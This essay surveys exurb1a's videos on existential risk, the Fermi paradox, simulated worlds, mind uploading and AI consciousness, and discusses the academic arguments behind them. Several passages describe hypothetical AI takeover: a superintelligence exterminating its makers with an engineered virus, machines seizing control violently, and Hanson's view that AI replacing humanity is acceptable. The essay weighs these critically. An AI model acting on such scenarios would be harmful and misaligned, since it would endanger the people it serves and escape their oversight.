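# exurb1a's videos on existential risk, the Fermi paradox and humanity's far future

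## The channel and its videos on humanity's future

exurb1a is a YouTube channel of comic and philosophical videos, and also the pen name of the man who makes them and who writes science fiction on the side. The channel has been running since 2013. To judge by the titles, its subjects stretch from quantum mechanics and the history of Western philosophy to the care of introverts, but one interest keeps coming back: how long humanity will last, whether anyone else is out there, and what might come after people. Know Your Meme's *Exurb1a*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, picks out three topics as typical. They are the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow), transhumanism (the movement to carry human beings past their biological limits by technology) and simulated reality (the idea that the world is a program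 running on somebody's computer).

The channel's first video, uploaded on 27 September 2013, describes scientific accounts of time travel over a series of illustrations. "Oh hello, you're alive", a monologue of the philosophical thoughts a person might have over a lifetime, followed on 12 May 2014. A video on how likely it is that the universe is a simulation came out on 3 March 2015. "Humanity: Good Ending", a speculative timeline of the human future, came out on 8 February 2016.

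The wider audience seems to have arrived that spring. "How Casual Sex Should Work", a skit from 15 May 2016 in which people flirt at a bar with complete bluntness, passed 2 million views within four months. "The Universe in 4 Minutes", a humorous run through theoretical physics posted eight days later, passed 1.7 million over the following months. "Oh hello, you're alive" had taken up to three years to reach 620,000. Viewers apparently had more to say about the physics video than the skit, as it drew 3,500 comments to the skit's 1,300, or about three times as many per view.

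Around the same time, exurb1a set up a Twitter account and a Facebook page (March 2016), a Patreon page for paying supporters (April) and a website (May). A discussion forum on Reddit also opened that March. By the autumn, the channel had 254 patrons and the forum had about 1,700 subscribers. The Patreon page advertised "philosophy awkwardness and dick jokes", which is a fair description of the channel's tone. These figures come from the channel's first three years and don't indicate the size of its audience in 2026.

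The videos have grown much longer since then. A copy of exurb1a's video list stored on 13 July 2025 gives running times for 82 titles, apparently ordered from newest to oldest. The ten oldest average a little over four minutes and the ten newest a little over sixteen. None of the oldest 53 reaches ten minutes, but 22 of the newest 29 do. The longest, "The Rememberer", lasts nearly 28 minutes. The extra time leaves room to do more than state a puzzle and joke about it, such as raising objections or telling a whole short story, though running times alone can't show how exurb1a uses it.

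The videos also vary in format. The six that Know Your Meme describes include a monologue, an imagined timeline, a skit with characters and several comic explainers. The format matters when working out what exurb1a believes. An explainer on simulated worlds may set out somebody else's argument without endorsing it. A timeline of the future may be a forecast, a hope or just a story, and a joke can be any of these too.

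Exurb1a's fiction is better documented in writing than the videos. *The Fifth Science* (Exurb1a, 2018) collects twelve stories about a Galactic Human Empire built on four sciences: logic, physics, psychology and sociology. People spend 100,000 years spreading through the galaxy, and then a fifth science destroys the empire. The stories run from the empire's beginnings to its last days, when humans have fallen back into savagery and forgotten how to fold space. In between, some mathematicians try to wake the universe up. Exurb1a dedicates the book to the engineers and scientists who will one day build minds, greeting them "from a time when we thought it was all magic". The book opens with a timeline of a "500 year Climb" and closes with notes on how each story came about.

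Readers who already knew the channel recognised its voice in the book. One of them, in a Goodreads review of January 2019, was pleased at how well the humour and the "ability to trigger an existential crisis" carried over to print, and credited the book with helping to turn an interest in machine learning into a career. Benno Krojer, reviewing it that October, loved the book but thought the video style came through too strongly at times, in phrasing that seemed odd in literature. These reviewers are mostly fans and may be generous, but they agree that the book raises large metaphysical questions in a casual, joking voice. That voice is also self-mocking. The author's note on Goodreads describes the channel as "subpar", and a less friendly reviewer found the constant running-down of his own work transparent.

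A passage that one reader copied from the book gives some idea of how the tone shifts. The narrator starts with the mayfly, which lives for about a day, and suggests that the human race may be just as short-lived on the universe's timescale. He then recalls the billions of years of chance behind everyone now alive, notes that people have arrived at the party, and advises the reader to go for a walk. The humor comes from moving from the cosmic to the domestic in a few lines.

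Richard, a Goodreads reviewer, made a sharper complaint in December 2021 about how the book imagines the future. He enjoyed the stories but thought their author was struggling against the limits of imagination. Hundreds of thousands of years on, people still use computers and still have to cross space to get from one place to another. He compared the book with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy, whose galactic empire felt to him like the 1950s, and blamed a habit of imagining the future as a straight continuation of the present. The objection is a good one, and it applies well beyond this book, because anyone who describes humanity's distant future, in a story or a forecast, has to work from what exists today.

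### Four terms

Much of the discussion around these subjects turns on four terms, all of them older than the channel.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use with a 2002 paper. Because the definition covers more than extinction, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived through it. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The fallen empire of *The Fifth Science* is a borderline case, since people survive but have lost nearly everything they had achieved. Whether it counts depends on whether they ever recover it.

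In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the standard reason for putting so much weight on humanity's potential. If all goes well, he said, human history has barely started, and the species could survive for billions of years and flourish in ways nobody can now imagine. He argued that humanity has acquired the power to throw all of that away before acquiring the wisdom not to. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born will find this less moving, and will think extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it.

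The idea of existential risk is older than the term. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argued in an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus that Enlightenment thinkers discovered existential risk and that earlier thought had no place for it. In most older stories about the end of the world, a god ends it for a reason and something follows, whereas extinction as a natural event leaves nobody to draw a lesson from it. In the podcast episode *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Luke Robert Mason extended this history to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and what it suggests about humanity's place in the universe. This history is a scholarly counterpart to the pairing of human extinction with the lack of any sign of alien life, which recurs among exurb1a's titles.

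The academic field has changed more than once. In a critical history of it, Beard and Torres (2024) distinguish three approaches. The earliest grew from a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook and dealt with the risks that came with it. A later one was based on longtermism, an ethical view that is concerned with creating as much value as possible and has close links to the effective altruism movement. A third developed where the field overlapped with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The three topics that Know Your Meme lists as typical of exurb1a all fit the earliest approach. It is unclear whether exurb1a got them from academic writing, science fiction or the internet at large.

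The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The expectation rests on the galaxy's size and age. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that spread at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, which is long enough for this to have happened many times. Some proposed answers involve a Great Filter, which is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilisation that spreads through space.

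A *posthuman* is a descendant or creation of humanity whose abilities go far beyond present human limits. Science fiction writers used the word before the transhumanists of the 1990s, including Bostrom, gave it something like this technical sense. The definition is deliberately broad about physical makeup, so it would include both a machine and a person with a rebuilt body who lives for ten thousand years.

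*Superintelligence* means a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine", and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did most to popularize the current term. Its meaning overlaps with that of "posthuman". A superintelligent machine that people built would be posthuman, but a posthuman could also have ordinary intelligence and a very long life.

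These definitions can conflict. Suppose biological humans die out because their descendants have all turned themselves into something else. That is literally human extinction, but if the descendants do everything Ord hopes for, it is hard to say what potential has been lost. The word "posthuman" leaves open whether these successors continue humanity or replace it.

### The relevant videos

Going by their titles or descriptions, fourteen videos bear on these matters fairly directly.

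| Group | Title | Length | Date | Evidence of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and aliens | First Contact | 4:07 | Mar 2015–May 2016 | Title only |
| | How to Colonise the Galaxy | 5:09 | Mar 2015–May 2016 | Title only |
| | Where Be Aliens? | 5:56 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| | We're the Last Humans Left | 8:01 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| | so you want to build a nuke | 6:26 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
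| | 8 Million Species of Aliens | 21:24 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| Simulation and successors | Are We Living In A Simulation? | 4:06 | 3 Mar 2015 | Short description |
| | Humanity: Good Ending | Unknown | 8 Feb 2016 | Short description |
| | Problems With Mind Uploading | 6:59 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| | How Will We Know When AI is Conscious? | 22:38 | By Nov 2023 | Title only |
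| Meaning | Oh hello, you're alive | 3:47 | 12 May 2014 | Short description |
| | Meaning is a Jumper That You Have to Knit Yourself | 9:43 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| | You Will Never Do Anything Remarkable | 10:40 | May 2016–Feb 2023 | Title only |
| | Absurdism \| How to Party at the End of Meaning | 11:21 | By Sept 2023 | Title only |

The exact dates come from Know Your Meme. The ranges are inferred from the order of the 2025 list, which appears to run from newest to oldest because the five videos with known dates fall in that order. "First Contact", for example, sits between the simulation video and "How Casual Sex Should Work". "How the Frogs Cooked Dinner", tenth from the top, was online by February 2023, so the videos below it should be older than that. The list dates from July 2025 and doesn't include anything exurb1a has uploaded since.

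"Humanity: Good Ending" is missing from that list and has probably been removed from the channel. Know Your Meme shows it next to the simulation video, with one removal notice beneath both and no indication of which video it refers to. The notice most likely refers to "Humanity: Good Ending", because the simulation video was still on the list in 2025, presumably under the title "Are We Living In A Simulation?". It is unclear who removed the video or why.

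For eleven of the fourteen videos, the only evidence is a title, a running time and a rough date. The other three also have a description of about a sentence each. No transcript of any of the fourteen has turned up. Titles are poor evidence of what a video covers, especially when their author jokes in them. "8 Million Species of Aliens" sounds like a video about extraterrestrials, but eight million or so is also a common estimate of the number of species on Earth, so it could just as well be about life here. "How You're Probably Going to Die", which is not in the table, might be about human extinction or about how individuals die.

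The arguments associated with these subjects have known authors. Bostrom made the simulation argument. Absurdism, which goes back to Albert Camus, is the view that people seek a meaning the world does not supply and should live fully anyway. Readers can judge the reasoning on its merits whether or not exurb1a repeats it.

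## Human extinction and the absence of aliens

Five of exurb1a's videos have titles that suggest extinction or aliens: "Genocide Bingo", "Where Be Aliens?", "First Contact", "so you want to build a nuke" and "8 Million Species of Aliens". Only their titles and running times are available, so it is unclear which dangers or explanations he names, how he ranks them, or whether he includes AI. The title "Genocide Bingo" suggests a list of ways humanity might end, but the video could just as easily be about past genocides. It lasts about six minutes and probably came out no later than May 2016, judging by its place next to "How Casual Sex Should Work" in exurb1a's video list.

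In the written literature, a 1998 argument by the economist Robin Hanson links human extinction to the absence of aliens.

### The Great Filter

According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), David Viewing was probably the first to spell out the paradox behind Fermi's lunchtime question, in 1975. There is still no sign of an alien civilization.

Hanson reasoned that a planet has to get through a series of steps before its civilisation can fill the space around it. He listed nine: a suitable star system, a molecule that can reproduce (such as RNA), simple single-celled life, complex single-celled life, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached now, and an explosion of colonisation. No one within view seems to have completed the last step, so at least one of the nine must be very hard. That obstacle,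 whether one step or several, is the Great Filter. The list is partly guesswork, but the argument depends only on the steps' combined difficulty.

The worrying question is where the filter lies. Suppose there are N suitable planets, each with a chance p of producing a civilisation at humanity's present stage, and that such a civilisation has a chance q of spreading. The expected number of spreading civilisations is then N × p × q, and the silence suggests that this is about 1 or less. This limit is rough, because an empty sky would still occur 37% of the time if the true average were 1. It would occur 5% of the time at an average of 3, and less than once in 20,000 at an average of 10.

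With ten billion suitable planets (N = 10^10), the trade-off looks like this:

| Chance of reaching our stage (p) | Civilisations that reach it | Highest q that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 1,000,000 | About 10^-6 |
| 10^-7 | 1,000 | About 10^-3 |
| 10^-10 | 1 | Near 1 |

In the bottom row, humanity has already got past the unlikely step and may face few obstacles ahead. In the top row, a million civilisations have reached humanity's present stage and almost none went further. They may have died out, but q would also be low if they stayed at home or found interstellar travel too hard. It is also an average, and humanity could differ from it.

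Whatever keeps q low has to be extremely reliable. If 99% of a million civilisations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left to spread. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Nick Bostrom as saying that a technology can act as the filter only if virtually every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always ends in disaster.

A model in that 2017 paper shows how a small risk could do this. In the model, a million people each have the means to destroy their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing it. The yearly risk to everyone is about one in a thousand, which gives a civilisation an even chance of lasting 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive. The arithmetic is right, but the model assumes that the risk never falls, so no civilisation ever finds a defence or moves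 some of its people out of reach.

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Darren Dougan (2026) proposes a gentler candidate, in which intelligent species invent contraception, have fewer and fewer children, and dwindle away. This too would have to happen nearly everywhere. A single subgroup that kept having large families and passed on the habit could break the pattern.

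### Why alien life would be bad news

Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for life on Mars would find nothing. His reason, which follows from the table, is that the silence limits p and q together, so any discovery that raises p must lower q.

Suppose someone thinks the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, somewhere between microbes and humans, or still ahead. If a probe then found microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, life would have started twice around one star. Its origin couldn't be the hard step, and the chance that the filter lies ahead would rise from a third to a half. If the probe found fossils of complex animals, most of the steps between microbes and humans would look easy too, and the filter would most likely lie ahead.

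The discovery would only give people evidence about the odds, without making the future any more dangerous. The life would also need to have arisen independently. Meteorites carry material between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes related to life on Earth would show very little. A signal from an old civilisation that had spread across many stars would be reassuring in this one respect, because it would show that at least one civilisation had survived long enough to spread.

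### The reply that there is no paradox

All of this assumes that the silence is surprising. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argued that it isn't, and criticised the usual way of using the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those that produce life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people who use the equation put in a single best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming certainty about values nobody knows.

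"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show the problem with single estimates. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^-44. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the galaxies are empty, even though the average number of civilisations is still 100. This is because several factors can be small at once in the random draws, which makes their product much smaller.

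Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation. Their estimates for the seven factors gave an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, because a few scenarios with very many civilisations raise the average. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, they put the probability that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raised the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends assume only that a scan of 1,000 stars found nothing, while the high ends assume that civilisations which spread would have settled our part of the galaxy by now.

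Most of this comes from one factor, the origin of life. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which a critic could fairly call a judgement rather than a measurement. To address that objection, the paper also draws at random from other researchers' published guesses, and it still finds a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. These chances are lower, but still high enough to make an empty sky unsurprising.

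Their result also makes the Great Filter much less threatening. Finding no aliens most changes the estimates that were least certain to begin with. In their model, it lowers the median estimate of how many planets develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but at most roughly halves the median lifetime of a civilisation. They concluded that the absence of aliens is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

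They also gave the conditions under which this would stop being true, one of which is that scientists narrow their uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars would narrow it considerably. So Bostrom's worry seems to survive conditionally, in that the silence isn't alarming now but one discovery could make it so.

### Civilisations that expand

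Hanson later returned to the subject with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson in a paper called "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare". Dave Moore, reviewing it for the website Centauri Dreams, considered it a significant advance on the Fermi paradox.

The four instead start by asking why humanity appeared so early. Some stars will shine for trillions of years. If evolution has to pass several hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises steeply with time. With six steps, doubling the time makes success about 64 times as likely. Most civilisations should therefore arise on long-lived planets in the far future, but humanity appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old.

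The proposed explanation is that "loud" civilisations limit the time in which others can evolve. They expand quickly, visibly change the space they take over and prevent new civilisations from evolving there. Any civilisation that evolves naturally must do so before the available space is taken, so it finds that it is early in the universe's history. It also tends to see an empty sky, because light from a very fast frontier arrives only shortly before the frontier does.

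The model has three parameters: how many hard steps there are, how often loud civilisations arise and how fast they expand. These can be estimated from Earth's history, the date of humanity's appearance and the lack of visible signs of loud civilisations. On these estimates, loud civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also implies that "quiet" civilisations, which do not expand, are rare. For our galaxy to have held even one other quiet civilisation, the chance of a quiet civilisation turning loud would have to be as low as about one in 10,000.

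On this account, the silence is partly due to timing and doesn't require any civilisation to have been wiped out. The model's weak point is the assumption that humanity is early. If small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, humanity isn't particularly early and there is less for the model to explain.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) questions a different assumption, that expansion would be easy to see. A frontier of small, dim machines could pass unnoticed.

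### AI as the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett made the best-known case that AI stops civilisations in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argued that every technical civilisation is likely to develop AI, and that rival groups will turn it into a weapon before it is superintelligent, perhaps setting off a nuclear war. A superintelligence might then see little point in supporting biological creatures that need so much energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus.

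Settling several planets would give a civilisation some protection, since if one world fell, the others could learn from it. But Garrett thinks AI develops much faster than spaceflight. AI is mostly a problem of computation, while colonies have to deal with energy, materials and the harshness of space. He estimated that if the disaster usually comes before the colonies, a civilisation that communicates by radio lasts about 100–200 years.

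Garrett put this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, about 0.01 civilisations arise per year, so a lifetime of 100–200 years leaves only one or two in the galaxy at a time, which fits the failure of radio searches. This is weak support for his figure, because he based it on a guess about AI and spaceflight rather than a measurement, and much longer lifetimes fit the silence too. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, found that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact limits technological civilisations to about 5,000 years. That is at least 25 times Garrett's figure, and they present it as an upper bound rather than a prediction. If life or intelligence rarely evolves, which Sandberg and colleagues consider plausible, the sky would be quiet however long civilisations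 lasted.

A more basic objection is that an AI that killed its makers would still be there. It wouldn't need air or food and could wait out a journey of thousands of years, so it might be better at spreading than they were. Replacing the makers therefore doesn't lower q in the worked example. This makes AI a poor explanation for the silence, though it doesn't make AI any safer for the people it replaces.

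Garrett saw part of this problem, granting that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He took the lack of any sign of one as further evidence for a filter, and in his conclusion he wrote of disasters that end both the biological civilisation and its machine successor. That is a much stronger claim than that AI outpaces spaceflight. An early nuclear war might destroy everything, but a superintelligence capable of wiping out a species seems less likely to die out afterwards, and it would have to do so nearly every time for the filter to work.

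Self-replicating probes, which would copy themselves using local materials, strengthen the objection. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter coming after this technology is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, presumably because the probes would carry on without their makers. Dougan concludes that machines will never become conscious, since we don't see them colonising the universe. That doesn't follow, because a probe can copy itself without being conscious.

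In the more recent *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) suggests instead that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived, but that we could detect each one only briefly. A civilisation becomes detectable when its technology is powerful enough to notice from another star, and stops being detectable when it moves on to methods we don't know how to look for. If its technology improves a millionfold in between, the detectable period in years is about 14 divided by the yearly growth rate. In an update, *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) estimates this period at around 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, 100 years if it doubles every five, and under 20 years for machine civilisations that grow faster still. He cites Earth as a partial example because it leaked radio from a few powerful transmitters from about 1930 to 1990, and has since moved to huge numbers of weak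 digital devices.

The 2025 paper replaces the lifetime in the Drake equation with this window and again finds one or two detectable civilisations, for a window of 100–200 years. The formula gives the same answer whether AI destroys civilisations or advances them beyond what we can detect, so we can't tell the two apart by counting radio signals. The window doesn't explain why none of these flourishing civilisations has left anything conspicuous behind. Garrett accepts that old beacons and giant structures could outlast the window, and recommends looking for waste heat.

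Perhaps we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are run by AI that has no interest in expanding. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would not colonise the galaxy for prestige or romance. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a more mundane explanation, in which technology reaches its limits and the motive to explore weakens too.

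Ivliev replies to Popov that even an AI with no interest in empire might want backups. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space could supply in hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star within 100 light years. A civilisation that cares at all about surviving, and faces any risk at home, should think this worth the effort. Not every civilisation has to agree, because a single old one could seed a large region by itself.

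Ivliev thinks AI makes the silence harder to explain because it removes most of the cost of expansion. He concludes that stable civilisations with self-sustaining robotic industry in space probably never arose near enough to reach us. He allows that AI may be one of the things that destroys civilisations before they reach that stage, and guesses that humanity is 50–200 years away from it.

But his conclusion relies on the absence of probes that he expects to be small, dim and mostly dormant. Surveys of about 100,000 galaxies have ruled out civilisations that use most of their galaxy's starlight, but they would not detect such probes. Ivliev himself describes searches for alien artefacts as underdeveloped, and suggests looking on the Moon, among the asteroids and in stable orbits around the Solar System.

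## Simulated worlds, posthumans and AI successors

Most numerical answers to the question in exurb1a's title "Are We Living In A Simulation?" go back to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom imagined a civilisation with enough computing power to run ancestor simulations, recreations of its own past detailed enough to include the minds of the people in it. He estimated that a computer the size of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. If a brain performs at most 10^17 per second, and about 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, all the thinking in human history comes to about 10^37 operations, which the computer could perform in a tiny fraction of a second. Each simulation would take so little computing power that a few interested civilisations could run huge numbers of them.

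The average number of ancestor simulations per civilisation, x, is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, multiplied by the fraction of posthuman civilisations that run such simulations and by the average number each of those runs. If a simulation contains about as many minds as a real history does, there are x simulated minds for every real one, and the simulated share of all minds is x/(x + 1).

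If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, a tenth of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million, there are on average 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulations per civilisation. The share of people who are simulated would then be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Bostrom added that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should use that share as the probability that they are.

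*The Simulation Argument FAQ* concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before becoming posthuman, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

A Great Filter that still lay ahead would make the first of these true. Extinction caused by AI might not be enough, though, because the AI could run the simulations itself. The second could be true if posthumans thought it cruel to recreate history's wars and famines, but nearly all of them would have to agree. In the example above, the simulated share would fall to 1% only if just one posthuman civilisation in a million ran simulations.

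Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, rather than concluding that we live in a simulation. Others have been more confident that we do, notably Elon Musk, who said in 2016 that the chance that we live in the original reality was one in billions.

The astronomer David Kipping answered that kind of confidence in 2020 with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. He merged Bostrom's first two possibilities into one hypothesis, that nobody runs ancestor simulations, and gave it a probability of one half. If it's true, we are certainly real. Otherwise, using the share from the example, 99.9% of minds are simulated, so the overall chance that we are simulated is 0.5 × 0.999, or just under 50%. It stays below half however many simulations are added. If people ever ran such simulations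 themselves, the hypothesis that nobody runs them would be false, and the probability would jump to about 99.9%.

The weak point in Kipping's calculation is that he gives each hypothesis a probability of half because he has no reason to favour either. By the same reasoning, someone who kept Bostrom's three possibilities separate could give each a third, and would get a lower probability that we live in a simulation. The calculation is a good reply to Musk, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's three-way conclusion, since it only weighs the parts against each other.

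### Whether a simulated person would feel anything

The calculation also depends on simulated people being conscious. Bostrom assumed that a mind could run on silicon as well as on brain cells. Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness* describes a strong form of this idea, computational functionalism, which holds that something is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation.

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness. Gardels (2026) introduces Seth's prize-winning essay on the subject in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth ties consciousness to life, particularly to the work a body does to keep itself alive. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980, observing that a computer-simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

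If Seth is right, we can rule out the simulation argument's third possibility, because anyone who is conscious could be sure of not being a computer simulation, however large x might be. Functionalists can reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated calculator really adds, and thinking may be more like adding than like raining. It is much harder to say whether *feeling* is like adding, as Bostrom's argument requires.

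### Who inherits the future

According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, anyone who believes that humans have a good chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor simulations must also believe, to be consistent, that we are living in a simulation now. Optimists about humanity's future can avoid this conclusion if their forecast doesn't include ancestor simulations.

Know Your Meme links the timeline in "Humanity: Good Ending" to transhumanism, which suggests that humanity's heirs are people who have altered themselves, or whatever those people become. The description doesn't mention AI.

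Judging by one viewer's comment, the "last humans" in "We're the Last Humans Left" could well be *Homo sapiens*, the only human species still alive, rather than survivors of a catastrophe. The viewer recommended Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* to anyone who liked the video, and that book opens at a time when several human species shared the Earth and ends by asking what might replace ours. Another viewer noted that exurb1a reworks Percy Shelley's "Ozymandias", a poem in which a traveller describes the broken statue of a king who boasted of works that have since vanished. The choice of poem suggests that the video is partly about how little of a great power may last, though neither viewer mentions what comes after us.

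"How to Colonise the Galaxy", "Wheel of Future History" and "10,000 More Years of the Scientific Method" are known only by title, so it isn't clear whether the colonists in the first are people.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. On this view, people could still be part of the future, but only if they became machines.

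In the Info-Tech podcast episode *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the Great Filter, argues that we should think of AI as our descendants and that AI replacing us may be part of civilisation's natural evolution. He worries more about how human culture is evolving than about technology.

The comparison between AI successors and human descendants is partly fair. A Roman would probably be appalled by much of modern life, and few people think that makes the modern world a catastrophe. If we accept that our great-great-grandchildren will have strange values, it's fair to ask why strange values should count so heavily against machines. But the comparison only really suits a slow, voluntary handover. Machines could also end up in charge through a violent takeover, which is unlike the way children usually succeed their parents.

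It also matters whether AI successors can enjoy anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. From outside, that society might look like a flourishing one. If the machines feel nothing, most of what Toby Ord and others hope for in humanity's long future would be lost, even though civilisation carried on.

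### Whether a copy of a person is that person

Mind uploading seems to offer a way to keep humans in the future. It is unclear which problems exurb1a means in "Problems With Mind Uploading", but there are at least three. A computer might not be able to simulate a brain accurately, the simulation might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be a different person from the original.

The third is the strangest, because perfect technology wouldn't solve it. Chalmers describes two ways of uploading. Surgeons could replace the brain a little at a time, or scan the whole brain and load the result into a computer. Suppose they scan a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave, and it seems obvious that BioDave is the original. DigiDave remembers Dave's childhood but began to exist only after the scan. If the scan instead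 destroys the brain, DigiDave is exactly the same, so it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

Gradual replacement suggests the opposite answer. Surgeons swap 1% of Dave's brain for circuits that do the same job, then another 1% the next month, and so on for 100 months. Dave goes to work and recognises his friends throughout. Replacing 1% of his brain surely doesn't kill him, and it wouldn't be natural to say that he died in any particular month. If Dave survives the slow version, he might also survive one that takes a day, or even a second, and a one-second replacement is very close to a destructive scan.

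Both arguments are persuasive, but they can't both be right. A critic of the gradual argument might say that small steps can add up to a large change, just as removing grains one by one eventually gets rid of a heap of sand. A critic of the scanning argument might follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that strict identity isn't what matters in survival. If Dave's memories, character and plans continue, he has most of what he should want, even if they continue in two places. Chalmers would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

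Anyone who finds Parfit's answer comforting can test it on a harder case, in which the scan goes well, DigiDave wakes up, and a doctor then tells BioDave that he has an hour to live. BioDave may be glad that someone will finish his novel and look after his children, but still feel that he is about to die.

The answer also depends on what an uploaded person would be. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, finds problems with each of the views he considers: that there are no selves, or that an uploaded person is an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, or a simulated object. Some of the problems are easy to see. If the person is the computer, moving the program to a newer machine leaves the person behind. If the person is the pattern, a thousand computers running it would seem to contain only one person.

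If uploading doesn't preserve people, a civilisation of uploads would consist of new beings with our memories. They would be closer to Hanson's AI descendants than to us.

### Knowing whether an AI is conscious

A viewer who shared "How Will We Know When AI is Conscious?" on a forum about AI risk said that, despite its title, the video doesn't make the common mistake of claiming that only a conscious AI could be dangerous. The viewer thought it covered several of the forum's usual topics well enough to be a light introduction for friends. Another member thought the video still seemed to confuse consciousness with agency, roughly the capacity to form aims and act on them.

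Nobody can check either reading against exurb1a's words without a transcript, but the two are compatible. exurb1a could warn in a video that an unfeeling machine might kill everyone and, a few minutes later, talk as though a machine would start wanting things as soon as it became conscious.

Consciousness is worth distinguishing from agency. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains consciousness with examples such as the sting of a pinch or the feeling of being thirsty. To be conscious is to have experiences of any kind, so that there is something it's like to be you, and this doesn't require a plan. The critical forum member pointed out that someone can be awake and coherent, with a sense of self, yet have little intention. People also already build software that pursues goals over many steps but isn't known to be conscious.

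How dangerous an AI is depends mainly on its agency and ability. A program trying to take over a power grid would do the same damage whether or not it was conscious. Consciousness could still affect the danger indirectly, for example if a machine that suffered came to resent its owners, or if people refused to switch off a machine because they thought it could suffer.

The same forum member made the bolder claim that consciousness is easy to produce by accident but agency is not. Another member objected that this is backwards, because we know how to build software agents and can hardly define consciousness. They also asked how anyone would know they had produced consciousness, since no instrument measures experience. This is a good objection, because without a way to detect consciousness, even someone with good theoretical reasons to think it is common can't point to a single case outside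 the animals we already credit with it.

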